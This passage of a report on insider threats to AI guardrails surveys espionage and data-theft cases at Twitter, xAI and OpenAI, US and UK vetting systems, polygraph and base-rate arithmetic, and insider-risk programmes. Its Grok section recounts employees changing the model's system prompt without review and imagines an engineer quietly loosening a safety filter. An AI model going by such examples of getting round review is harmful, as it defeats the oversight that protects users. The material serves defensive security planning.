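Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East from 2013 to 2015. Prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official private information about two critics of the Saudi government, one of whom had more than a million followers. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at the company, allegedly accessed more than 6,000 accounts without authorisation between May and November 2015. The information in them included email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, which could help a government identify people who post anonymously. These details come from the San Francisco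 Examiner's report on the criminal complaint.

Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015, but prosecutors said he kept working for the Saudi government by passing its requests to his former colleagues. They said he was paid more than $300,000 in total. He still knew whom to ask at Twitter, which supports CISA's decision to count former staff as insiders.

Twitter officials confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about him. If so, Twitter's own monitoring did not expose him, even though he had accessed thousands of accounts over six months. His quick departure also illustrates a hard choice for investigators, who warn a suspect if they interview him early but leave him with access if they wait.

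By the time prosecutors charged Alzabarah, he was out of reach of the US courts. A jury found Abouammo guilty in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, as Mint notes. That was seven years after he left the company.

Twitter's main failure was giving employees more access than their jobs required. According to the complaint, Twitter restricted user information from December 2015 to employees whose duties required it, which implies that more employees had access before then. A partnerships manager, for example, has little need for a critic's phone number. Reviewers of flagged conversations also handle users' private information, so the Twitter case is more relevant to them than any theft of designs.

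### xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li

Some insiders have been accused of taking files before leaving for a competitor. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop Grok and had accepted a job at OpenAI. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before he resigned, after selling about $7 million of its stock. xAI said that its staff found the copying when reviewing security logs, and that Li admitted at a meeting that he had taken files and tried to hide it.

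In early September 2025, a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order prevents possible harm while a case continues, and it does not establish that the allegations are true. Because this was a civil suit by xAI against a former employee, xAI chose which facts to put forward, and it had a commercial interest in slowing a rival.

If xAI's account is accurate, it could identify what had happened from its logs, but its controls did not stop the files from being taken. Such disputes are common in the industry. Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple have also been in litigation over claims that departing employees took confidential files to their new jobs.

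### Unauthorised changes to Grok

The two Grok incidents of 2025 involved no known theft. Each time, someone at xAI changed the system prompt, Grok's standing instructions.

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because xAI let them see Grok's instructions. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said publicly that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, believing it would help. The company removed the line, which a colleague should have reviewed before it was added.

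The second change was more conspicuous. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users on X, Musk's social network, who had asked about something else. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change broke company policy, and the person had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. xAI did not publicly name anyone.

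It then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that anyone could inspect them. It also promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

xAI's promise of mandatory review amounts to a two-person rule, and it addresses the failure the company described. xAI already knew after the February incident that one employee could change the prompt alone, yet a similar incident occurred three months later. To keep employees from bypassing review, the software has to block a change until a second person approves it.

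Requiring a second person to approve changes can prevent secret ones, but that person may still approve a bad change. In July 2025 Grok published antisemitic posts, including praise for Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions, not a rogue employee.

These incidents are imperfect evidence about guardrail reviewers. Nobody has shown that the people responsible worked on safeguards, and the changes concerned political answers, not filters against weapons or malware. No one outside xAI has confirmed how the changes came about, and a company embarrassed by its product has a reason to blame one unauthorised person. Still, by xAI's own account, one employee was able to change what a widely used model told the public, and this happened twice. Ordinary users would have seen nothing odd if an engineer had instead loosened a filter for a few kinds of dangerous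 request.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

None of these cases involves a guardrail reviewer accused of sabotage. The best-known accusation of sabotage at an AI developer concerns a ByteDance intern who was not a reviewer. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed him for maliciously interfering with the training of a model.

Freedom Bunker reports a more recent dispute, in which OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over how they had accessed and handled sensitive company information. They were not accused of tampering with a guardrail. The three deny mishandling or leaking anything, and OpenAI said in a memo that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

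The absence of a public case is weak evidence that such sabotage is rare. The public learns of an insider's act only if someone notices it, recognises it as deliberate and discloses it, and each step is more likely for theft than for a corrupt decision. Stealing a file leaves a record of the transfer, and someone can find a hidden recorder, but a corrupt decision to clear an account can look like an honest mistake.

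Two equally common kinds of insider betrayal could leave very different public records. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 employees steal files and another 20 each take a bribe to dismiss an alert. If the company detects half of the thefts, and half of those become public, outsiders will hear of five. If it detects one in 20 of the corrupt dismissals, and one in ten of those becomes public, outsiders will most likely hear of none.

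The law adds to the imbalance. Prosecutors have familiar statutes for stolen trade secrets, secret recordings and undeclared work for a foreign government, but it is much less obvious what crime an employee commits by judging a dangerous user too leniently, so a company might just dismiss him quietly. Companies also have a financial reason to avoid publicity. According to Mint, OpenAI and Anthropic are each expected to seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion when they first sell shares to the public. A company is more willing to discuss a case that makes its security look good, which is how OpenAI presented the Alfozan investigation.

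The bias makes it impossible to calculate a base rate. There is no public count of insiders who escaped detection, and AI companies do not publish counts of internal investigations. After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told reporters that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right that others exist, but the public cases don't support that number or any other. The cases may also exaggerate the role of foreign governments, since police and intelligence services look harder for spies than for employees who read strangers' conversations out of curiosity.

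The record proves only that it is possible for an engineer to copy secrets for a year at a company as technically capable as Google, and for one person to rewrite a chatbot's instructions. The accusation against Alfozan proves less, because Alfozan may still be acquitted.

### The cases compared

Insiders' actions were discovered fastest when people outside the company could see the effects. Users noticed what Grok was saying, while Google needed about 19 months and a tip about Ding's other job to discover his copying. The dates fit Martin and Mercer's observation that most known insiders turn after they join. Ding had been at Google for about three years before he began copying files, and Abouammo joined Twitter in 2013, the year before his alleged disclosures began.

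| Case | Role and legitimate access | Conduct | How it came to light | Legal outcome | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Engineer; offices and internal tools, but not the executive room | Allegedly recorded meetings and searched for material on Saudi dealings | Staff found a recorder; cameras and a bag pointed to him | Not-guilty plea to an interception charge; trial date 20 January 2027 | A room check worked late; physical access control failed |
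| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Software engineer; confidential data-centre designs | Copied AI trade secrets while working for Chinese companies | A late upload raised an alert; news of his own company led to a log search | Convicted in January 2026 | Monitoring missed the early copying; stored logs later revealed it |
| Abouammo, Twitter, 2014–15 | Media partnerships manager; user information | Passed on data about Saudi critics for money | US investigation | Convicted in 2022; 42-month sentence | Least privilege failed |
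| Alzabarah, Twitter, 2015 | Engineer; internal systems | Allegedly opened more than 6,000 accounts without authority | Reported warning from intelligence officials | Charged in 2019 after fleeing to Saudi Arabia | Least privilege and monitoring failed |
| Li, xAI, 2025 | Engineer; confidential files about Grok | Allegedly copied files before leaving for a rival | Log review, by xAI's account | Civil suit; temporary restrictions on his work | Logs worked; controls on copying failed |
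| Grok, February 2025 | xAI employee; system prompt | Added an instruction to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Trump | Users read the prompt | No known case | No effective second approval; openness worked |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unnamed person at xAI; system prompt | Directed answers on a political topic | Users saw irrelevant replies | No known case | Someone bypassed the review process |

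## How do sensitive organisations vet people, and how well does it work?

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and reliability before giving them access. Continuous vetting means repeating or automating those checks for as long as the access lasts. Governments, nuclear plants and high-security laboratories do both, so they are natural models for an AI company vetting its guardrail reviewers. Their checks are good at exposing false identities, hidden convictions and money trouble, but poor at identifying employees who will turn against the organisation, mainly because such people are so rare.

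### A US security clearance from start to finish

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. RAND, a research organisation, counts up to six steps in the American process, from a conditional job offer to continuous vetting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85 per cent of the US government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). It also carries out most of the investigations.

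A software engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance to work on a defence contractor's project can't apply for one herself. Her employer has to sponsor her, which it can do only because the project involves classified material. An AI company could not use this route to vet someone who reads flagged chatbot conversations, because those conversations are not classified.

The engineer gives her fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Deliberately lying on it is a federal crime. The government used the same three forms for more than 30 years, and in April 2026 DCSA began a small rollout of a simpler form to replace all three, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council oversees vetting across the federal government and launched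 the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform in 2018.

An agency may let a new worker start after a quick check of fingerprints and the most useful records. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of people being vetted do not have to wait for the final decision before starting work, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A malicious recruit could therefore work at an agency for weeks before vetting is finished, though not necessarily with access to secrets.

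Investigators then check police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret post, they also interview the engineer and people who know her. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA's initial investigations from April to June 2026 took an average of 82 days for high-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret access, and 57 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those with Secret access.

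The investigators collect facts, and an adjudicator decides what those facts mean. Since 2017 every federal agency has used the same criteria, set out in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4*. The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* lists the 13 subjects adjudicators consider. Four concern loyalties and outside ties: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Three concern behaviour: criminal conduct, personal conduct and sexual behaviour. Four concern money and health: financial considerations, alcohol consumption, drug involvement and psychological conditions. The last two are the handling of protected information and the use of information technology.

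The adjudicator weighs all reliable information about the applicant, good and bad, past and present, rather than adding up a score. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls this the whole-person concept. If our engineer owes $40,000 for a child's hospital treatment and is paying it back, the debt may count for little. If she ran up the same debt at a casino and left it off the questionnaire, it could end her application. The government resolves any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so the engineer gets less benefit of the doubt than a defendant in a criminal trial.

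An applicant who is refused a clearance can contest the decision. For contractors' employees, the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) governs the process. The government gives the applicant its reasons in writing. She can answer them, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and then take the case to an appeal board. The right to contest matters because records contain errors. For example, a debt or conviction may belong to someone else with the same name.

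If she gets the clearance, she goes into continuous vetting. Computers check records automatically, and investigators follow up when something such as an arrest turns up. Under the older system, investigators reviewed people again only after a fixed number of years. DCSA stopped offering those periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. By then the government had enrolled about 78 per cent of its vetted workforce, including contractors, in continuous vetting.

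The engineer also has to report some things herself, including many foreign contacts and trips. These duties come from a separate directive, listed as SEAD-3 in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance*. An American with a clearance would have had to report contacts like Abdulrahman Alfozan's alleged exchanges with a Saudi royal.

### How Britain, nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories do it

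In the UK, anyone with access to government assets must meet the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, according to *National security vetting* (2024), the government's guide to its clearance levels. Employers carry out this lowest level of vetting themselves, checking identity, the right to work in the UK, employment history and unspent convictions (those a person must still disclose). For a Security Check, which allows regular access to Secret material, the authorities also check the person's full criminal record, credit history and Security Service (MI5) records. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to Top Secret material, adds a detailed interview, interviews with referees and a full review of the person's finances, including those shared with a partner.

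British vetting also depends on how much damage a person could do. Someone who doesn't handle Secret documents at work may still need a Security Check if they could cause as much harm as someone who does, or if they know enough to piece together a Secret plan. By that test, a red-teamer who holds a full list of a model's weaknesses needs closer vetting than a colleague who opens more files but could do less damage with them.

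American nuclear power plants are a closer parallel to an AI company because a private firm decides who gets access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* makes the plant's operator decide who may enter protected areas without an escort. The rules also cover anyone who could use a computer to harm the plant's safety or security, even remotely. The operator must confirm the applicant's identity, question employers from the past three years, check her credit history and criminal record, speak to references outside her family and arrange a psychological assessment. A company official then judges whether she is trustworthy and reliable.

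Nuclear plant operators keep monitoring staff after the initial checks. Employees are trained to notice and report worrying behaviour in their colleagues, and supervisors review each person every year. Operators repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years for most staff, and at least every three years for security managers, network administrators, armed guards, reactor operators, people who search for contraband and people who grant access to others. The outside firms that collect the background information must also have their own staff checked. Nuclear plants thus examine the people who protect the system more closely than other staff. An AI company that followed their example would pay particular attention to its safeguards engineers and insider-risk analysts.

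The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program is stricter still. It covers people who work with nuclear explosives or with the quantities of nuclear material that need the most protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, it also covers people who don't handle the material but know about weaknesses in the systems that protect it on the road, a position very close to a red-teamer's.

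Everyone in the programme needs a Q clearance, the department's counterpart to Top Secret. Each year they go through a supervisor's review, a management evaluation, a security review and a medical assessment that includes an interview with a psychologist. They also face random drug and alcohol tests. *General requirements for HRP certification*, in the August 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, also excludes anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years.

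Before managers add a new kind of post to the programme, they must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary, and introduce those controls if practicable. The department is right to put controls first, because taking away a power that someone does not need is more dependable than trying to predict whether she will abuse it.

US laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which regulations call Tier 1 agents, share vetting with the government. The FBI checks each applicant against a list of legal prohibitions, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* (2013). The laboratory may not give anyone access until federal officials approve them. Anyone who could get hold of an agent counts as having access, even if they never work with it, according to the program's *Security Risk Assessments FAQs*.

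The laboratory then makes its own judgement. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*, it needs a procedure for assessing people before they start, and its responsible official makes the final decision about access. It also has to keep assessing them afterwards and give staff a way to report their own problems and their colleagues'. The program's examples of insider threats include an infiltrator who poses as a researcher, a researcher under coercion, and a researcher who misuses legitimate access after a major life change. Of these three, a check before hiring has a realistic chance of catching only the infiltrator.

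| System | Who decides | What the checks cover | How often | What disqualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance | A government adjudicator | Questionnaire, fingerprints, police and credit records; interviews for higher levels | Automated checks throughout; a new form every five years | Unresolved concerns under the 13 guidelines |
| UK Baseline Standard | The employer | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Before employment | Mostly the employer's judgement |
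| UK Security Check | Government vetting authorities | The baseline checks plus full criminal record, credit history and MI5 records | Review within 10 years, or 7 for some contractors | Unresolved security or financial concerns |
| UK Developed Vetting | Government vetting authorities | All of the above plus long interviews, referees and full finances | Review within 7 years | Unresolved security or financial concerns |
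| US nuclear plant access | An official at the operating company | Identity, past employers, credit, references, criminal record, psychological assessment | Supervisor's review every year; records every 5 years, or 3 for critical posts | Refusing consent, false answers, unreported arrests, or a finding of unreliability |
| Human Reliability Program | An Energy Department official | Q clearance, medical and psychological health, drugs, alcohol, conduct at work | Every year, with random tests in between | Illegal drug use, recent hallucinogen use, or any unresolved doubt about reliability |
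| Tier 1 pathogens | Federal officials first, then the laboratory | FBI records check; the laboratory's own assessment | Federal approval lasts up to 3 years; the laboratory's assessment is ongoing | Legal bars such as a serious conviction; otherwise the laboratory's judgement |

Some of the American rules may soon loosen. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security rules, including some on access authorisation, with broader goals. It also proposed lowering the annual rate of random drug testing for most plant workers. The commission expects the whole package to save between $561 million and about $1 billion over 30 years.

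In May the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) added an expiry date to the Human Reliability Program, which would end in July 2031 unless the energy secretary extends it. The department promised to withdraw the new rule if it drew significant objections. Both agencies argued mainly that they should review old rules and cut unnecessary burdens, and neither claimed to have found that the checks don't work.

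### When spies turn

Research on American spies supports Martin and Mercer's observation that most known insiders turn after they join. The US Defense Department's personnel-security research centre has studied such spies for decades. Its most recent study, Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 people. Most of those with clearances had not taken the job in order to spy, but turned after passing their checks, often because of money trouble, a grievance or a crisis at home. Robert Hanssen, for example, had been at the FBI for nearly four years before he first sold secrets.

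It is hard to put an exact percentage on this, because investigators can often establish when someone first passed on a secret but seldom when they first considered it. Some of the 209 also never held a clearance.

One clear exception is Ana Montes, whom Cuban intelligence recruited before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed its vetting and spied for 16 years. The studies include only people the authorities identified, so a well-trained infiltrator may be less likely to appear in them than an amateur who turned mid-career.

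Even so, the evidence favours checks that continue after hiring over one very thorough check at the start. Continuous vetting can still miss people, because it relies mostly on events that leave a record outside the workplace, such as an arrest or an unpaid debt. An aggrieved analyst or a prying reviewer may have a clean record on the day of the offence, so a company has to look at what people do at work to notice either of them.

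### Polygraphs and the arithmetic of rare spies

Some agencies try to detect lies with a polygraph, which measures breathing, sweating and signs of heart activity while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that these change when a person lies. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review, found that tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth at well above chance, though well below perfection, if the subjects had no training in beating them. The evidence was much weaker for screening, where the examiner has no particular incident to ask about and must ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever given secrets to a foreign power.

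The National Research Council then calculated what would happen if an agency screened 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a more accurate test than screening was likely to provide. An agency can set the threshold for failing wherever it likes, so the council worked out two cases:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
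| Set to protect loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the threshold that catches most spies, the agency has to investigate 1,606 employees to find eight spies, or about one in 200. The other threshold flags a manageable 41 people, but eight of the ten spies pass and may attract less suspicion than before. The National Research Council concluded that the choice between these thresholds was unacceptable for screening the Energy Department's employees.

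The US government still uses polygraphs in vetting, under a directive it revised in 2020, and people in some Human Reliability Program posts may have to take one. The best argument for polygraphs is that they prompt confessions, as they did from some NSA employees who had misused the agency's surveillance systems. People who believe the machine works may tell the truth even if it can't detect a lie.

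But relying on belief in the polygraph has risks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraphs after he had begun spying, and each pass gave his employer a reason to trust him. The National Research Council warned that too much confidence in the test could weaken security. A 1988 law generally forbids most private employers in the United States to use polygraphs on staff.

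### The same problem in a company of 2,000

When malicious people are rare, even a fairly accurate check flags mostly harmless ones. If an AI company had 2,000 staff, two of them malicious, a check that caught 80 per cent of malicious people and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones would flag about 100 harmless people and at most two malicious ones. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy rates are probably better than any real method of predicting betrayal achieves.

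On average, the check will flag 1.6 of the two malicious employees (80 per cent) and about 100 of the 1,998 harmless ones (5 per cent). A person picked at random from the resulting list of about 102 names has about a one in 63 chance of being malicious.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of staff who are malicious. Let *s* be the share of malicious people whom the check catches, and *f* the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags. Then:

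share of flagged people who are malicious = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The base rate matters enormously, as the next table shows for the same company and the same check:

| Malicious staff out of 2,000 | Malicious people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.1%) | 1.6 | 99.9 | 1.6% |
| 20 (1%) | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| 100 (5%) | 80 | 95 | 46% |
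| 200 (10%) | 160 | 90 | 64% |

A vendor's promise to detect 80 per cent of malicious insiders is of little use to a company unless it also knows the false-positive rate and the base rate, meaning the share of staff who are malicious insiders. Nobody knows the base rate at AI companies.

The base rate can rise sharply once something has gone wrong. If a secret leaks and only ten people knew it, one of whom must be responsible, the base rate within that group is 10 per cent. When the same check flagged someone in the group, it would be right about 64 per cent of the time. That makes it far more useful for an investigation than for screening the whole company, but more than one in three of the people it flagged would still be innocent.

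For a flagged employee to be as likely to be malicious as harmless, the company would have to cut the check's false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 0.08 per cent, which is fewer than two harmless people in the whole company. A more realistic step is to run a second check on the 102 people already flagged. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about six people remain flagged, and roughly one in five of them is malicious. But the two checks together catch only 64 per cent of malicious staff, because an insider who passes either check is cleared. Independence is also hard to achieve, since an engineer with relatives in China may worry both a background investigator and a counterintelligence specialist for the same reason.

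*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for people with clearances, calculates that federal continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a company of 2,000 would have about 90 alerts a year. Many would presumably concern debts or arrests and few would involve betrayal, but someone would have to look into each one. DCSA has struggled to keep up. According to the Performance Accountability Council, its backlog of alerts awaiting further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

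### What vetting achieves besides catching spies

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to using vetting to spot traitors. Vetting has other uses, and the case for some of them is much stronger.

Exposing a false identity is the most clear-cut part of vetting, because whether a social security number belongs to the person who gave it is a matter of fact, not a prediction about behaviour. Few honest applicants fail this check, and those who do can usually clear up the mistake with a document, so it can be worth running even if only one applicant in several thousand is an impostor. Nuclear operators must verify the number and compare fingerprints where they have them. Identity checks are the best defence against planted insiders, though they would not have stopped Montes, who used her real name.

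Vetting probably also deters some people from applying. Someone who has a forged degree or is being paid by criminals may prefer an employer that does not check. Nobody can count the people who stayed away for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Vetting can also find pressures on staff early enough to relieve them. An employee with gambling debts is easier to bribe, and an employer who learns of the debts early can help the employee or move them to other work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, someone in the Human Reliability Program who completes approved treatment for alcohol or drug use can return to duty, with unannounced tests for three years. Temporary removal from the programme is not in itself a reason to cut pay. The Federal Select Agent Program encourages laboratories to let staff opt out of access temporarily, for instance during a long illness, and laboratories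 do not have to report this to the programme.

These arrangements matter because people hide their problems when admitting them could cost them their jobs. The Human Reliability Program asks employees to report any condition that needs treatment, but it also decides any doubtful case against the employee. A sensible employee might therefore see a therapist in secret, or not at all. Candour also does little good unless somebody follows it up, which the investigators who vetted Bruce Ivins failed to do.

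The harm from false positives also depends on how the company responds to a flag. If the company with 102 flagged employees has a half-hour conversation with each of them, it spends 51 hours and annoys some people. If it dismisses them all, it damages the careers of about 100 innocent people and loses a twentieth of its staff. These numbers are a strong reason not to treat a flag as proof of guilt, but a much weaker reason not to check people at all.

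It is much harder to establish whether vetting reduces betrayal. The federal government publishes plenty of figures, but most are counts of days, forms and enrolments. In its report for spring 2026, the Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", largely because improvements to continuous vetting were late. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that even the data on how long clearances take, and on how readily agencies accept each other's clearances, were too unreliable for proper oversight.

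Contractors who depend on the system are also unsure how well it works. In a GAO survey, 45 per cent of them saw "no change" in their ability to manage risk when taking on new people, and another 24 per cent had no basis to judge, according to the National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*. The survey measured opinions about a reform, so it doesn't show how many insiders vetting has stopped. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have asked DCSA for more data.

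The government does not claim that checks are enough. The Department of Energy's *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* say that "no coercive policing could replace the self-discipline and integrity" of the people who hold government secrets. That follows if vetting cannot reliably identify the two malicious people in 2,000, because the organisation then depends on the other 1,998 to notice them and on narrow access to limit what they can do.

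### What a private company can copy

An AI company can run most of the pre-hire checks that a nuclear operator does, within the limits of employment and privacy law. It can confirm identity, education and the right to work, question past employers and references, and look at criminal and credit records. Britain's baseline standard includes many of the same checks, and employers routinely apply it.

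Some of the most useful practices work without investigating anyone's past or predicting who will become a threat. Nuclear operators keep a list of who may enter each vital area, and a manager who knows the work must reapprove it at least every 31 days. An AI company could do the same for access to its filters, unreleased models and queues of flagged conversations. It could also check its own vetting staff and let someone outside the hiring team review decisions to turn someone down. Staff would be more willing to report problems if the company moved people to other duties at full pay while it looked into a concern.

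Other parts of vetting need a government. Only the state can search the files of its intelligence services, and those files are probably the best source on applicants with secret ties to a foreign power. Nuclear operators can obtain FBI criminal records because the law allows it. The state can also punish people who lie on its questionnaires, while a company can usually only reject or dismiss people who lie on its own.

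Sharing information between employers is another difficulty. Nuclear operators must tell one another about people they have refused access, and anyone with a refusal on record cannot enter another plant, even with an escort, without going through the full process again. But if an AI company dismisses a reviewer for selling users' conversations, her next employer may learn little more than her job title and dates of employment.

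Requiring clearances for guardrail work would shut out a large part of AI companies' workforce, because the United States gives clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens and these companies employ many engineers from abroad. Nuclear plants vet workers without requiring clearances, and can accept foreign nationals after checking their immigration status and trying to obtain financial records from the countries where they have lived. However, a company may find it very hard to verify records from a distant or hostile country.

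Under the system for dangerous pathogens, the government searches the records that only it can see, and the employer, who understands the work, makes the final decision. AI companies could use a similar compromise for their few most dangerous posts, such as those that deal with biological weapons. It would probably need new legislation, and it would give the government a veto over some of the people who test AI models. An official who disliked a safety team's findings could use that veto to keep the team's members out of these posts.

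## How does an insider-risk programme watch people after they are hired?

An insider-risk programme is the permanent set of people, rules and tools an organisation uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders. Vetting misses most of the people who later do harm, so the programme has to work without knowing who they are. In *Control & Computer Security* (2025), retired FBI agent Steve Kelly told a conference on AI control that a large organisation doing high-risk work should assume an insider is already there and assign someone to look for one.

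An insider-risk programme can limit what one person can do and check changes to important systems, which helps against both malice and carelessness. There is much less evidence for software that tries to identify disloyal people from their behaviour, and heavy surveillance may make some loyal employees less loyal.

### Where the standards come from

The US government had no uniform approach to insider risk until after Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, gave WikiLeaks a huge number of secret documents in 2010. In October 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires an insider-threat programme at every agency that runs or uses classified computer networks. The order opens the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). Kelly recalled that agencies were still setting up their programmes when Edward Snowden took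 far more sensitive material from the NSA.

The minimum standards and the *National Insider Threat Policy* followed in November 2012. Each agency head must put a senior official in charge of gathering and analysing information from the security, counterintelligence, computer and personnel departments. The agency must be able to monitor activity on all its classified networks, and everyone with a clearance must sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring. Staff get training within 30 days of starting and once a year after that.

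Private companies with clearances have similar duties. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) lists a written plan, a named senior official, staff training and a yearly self-inspection. All these duties exist to protect classified information, so they do not cover most guardrail reviewers.

For monitoring staff after they are hired, an AI company has to rely on voluntary guidance. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, considers it usable by any organisation, however mature its security. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends 22 practices drawn from more than 3,000 incidents that Carnegie Mellon University has collected since 2001. Britain's National Protective Security Authority,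 which is part of MI5, advises employers to assess insider risk role by role. The details differ, but a company that followed any of this guidance would take roughly the same steps in roughly the same order.

### From critical assets to alerts

An insider-risk programme begins by listing what matters most to the organisation. Gardner and colleagues assume that no organisation will ever have enough money to prevent every incident, so it has to decide which losses it could not bear. Any AI company's list would include model weights. It should also include the settings of the safety filters, the record of known weaknesses, unpublished test results and users' conversations.

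Accounts of CISA's new guide differ on how much it helps with insider risk at AI companies. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports a warning that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. SecureWorld describes the guide's AI material as covering only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees. A company would be unwise to rely on the guide to identify its filters as critical assets.

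Next, the company works out which jobs give access to each asset and removes access that people do not need, a practice called least privilege. It also splits sensitive tasks so that no one person controls a whole task, which is called separation of duties. For example, the engineer who changes a filter should not also clear the alerts about it.

Staff will push back, because restrictions slow them down. Kelly worked in the office every day of the Covid pandemic and could not take his phone inside, which few software engineers would accept for long. Buck Shlegeris, the AI safety researcher who interviewed him, recounted that Snowden had obtained colleagues' passwords by saying he needed them for his work. Kelly thinks multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, would now defeat simple password sharing. He also said that most minor violations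 come from people trying to get their work done. Shlegeris worried that these harmless violations make a malicious insider harder to detect.

The company then logs what people do with the access they still have. American agencies' programmes can use records of network access, printing and the unauthorised use of memory sticks. For a guardrail reviewer, the useful record is which conversation she opened, what she decided and which case she was working on. If reviewers must enter a case number before opening a conversation, a search for a former boyfriend's chats will stand out because no case will match it.

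The company uses its logs to learn what is normal for each job, so that it can compare reviewers with others who do the same work. Suppose five analysts share a queue. Four of them clear about 4 per cent of flagged accounts, and the fifth clears 12 per cent. She may be getting the harder cases, or she may have misunderstood the policy, but the gap is still worth asking about. Software that compared her with the whole company would miss it.

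Monitoring software raises an alert when someone's activity departs far enough from normal. Alerts can also come from people. The American standards also require training in how to recognise and report worrying behaviour, and a secure electronic way to report it. A colleague may notice that someone has started taking an interest in a project that isn't his, which logs don't record well.

### From an alert to a decision

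An alert shows that something unusual happened, but a single department can rarely explain it. Suppose an analyst opens 300 old cases between midnight and three in the morning. Security can see which cases she opened and when. The personnel department knows that she received a formal warning the afternoon before. Her manager knows that he asked her to collect old cases for a training course, but he forgot to tell anyone else. Either the warning or the course could be the reason, so the company may misjudge her if it consults only one of these three.

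For this reason CISA recommends a mixed team drawn from security, human resources, legal, information technology and operations, with help from investigators, police or mental-health professionals where needed (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*, 2026). Lawyers should be involved from the start because they know which records the team may lawfully examine.

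The team should judge conduct. CISA's *Assessing Insider Threats* tells assessors to work from behaviours, not profiles, and to focus on helping the person of concern. Copying case files to a private drive is behaviour that would justify questions to anyone in the company, while having a cousin in Riyadh or Beijing is part of a profile.

The team's response depends on what it finds. Some employees mainly need support, and ExecutiveGov lists early help as one mark of an effective programme. The organisation works directly with people who seem to be heading towards harm and tries to intervene before they cause it. If the evidence points to deliberate wrongdoing, the team may restrict the person's access, investigate formally or call the police. Restricting access can give the team more time. Shlegeris noted that the FBI moved Robert Hanssen to a post without sensitive information before arresting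 him.

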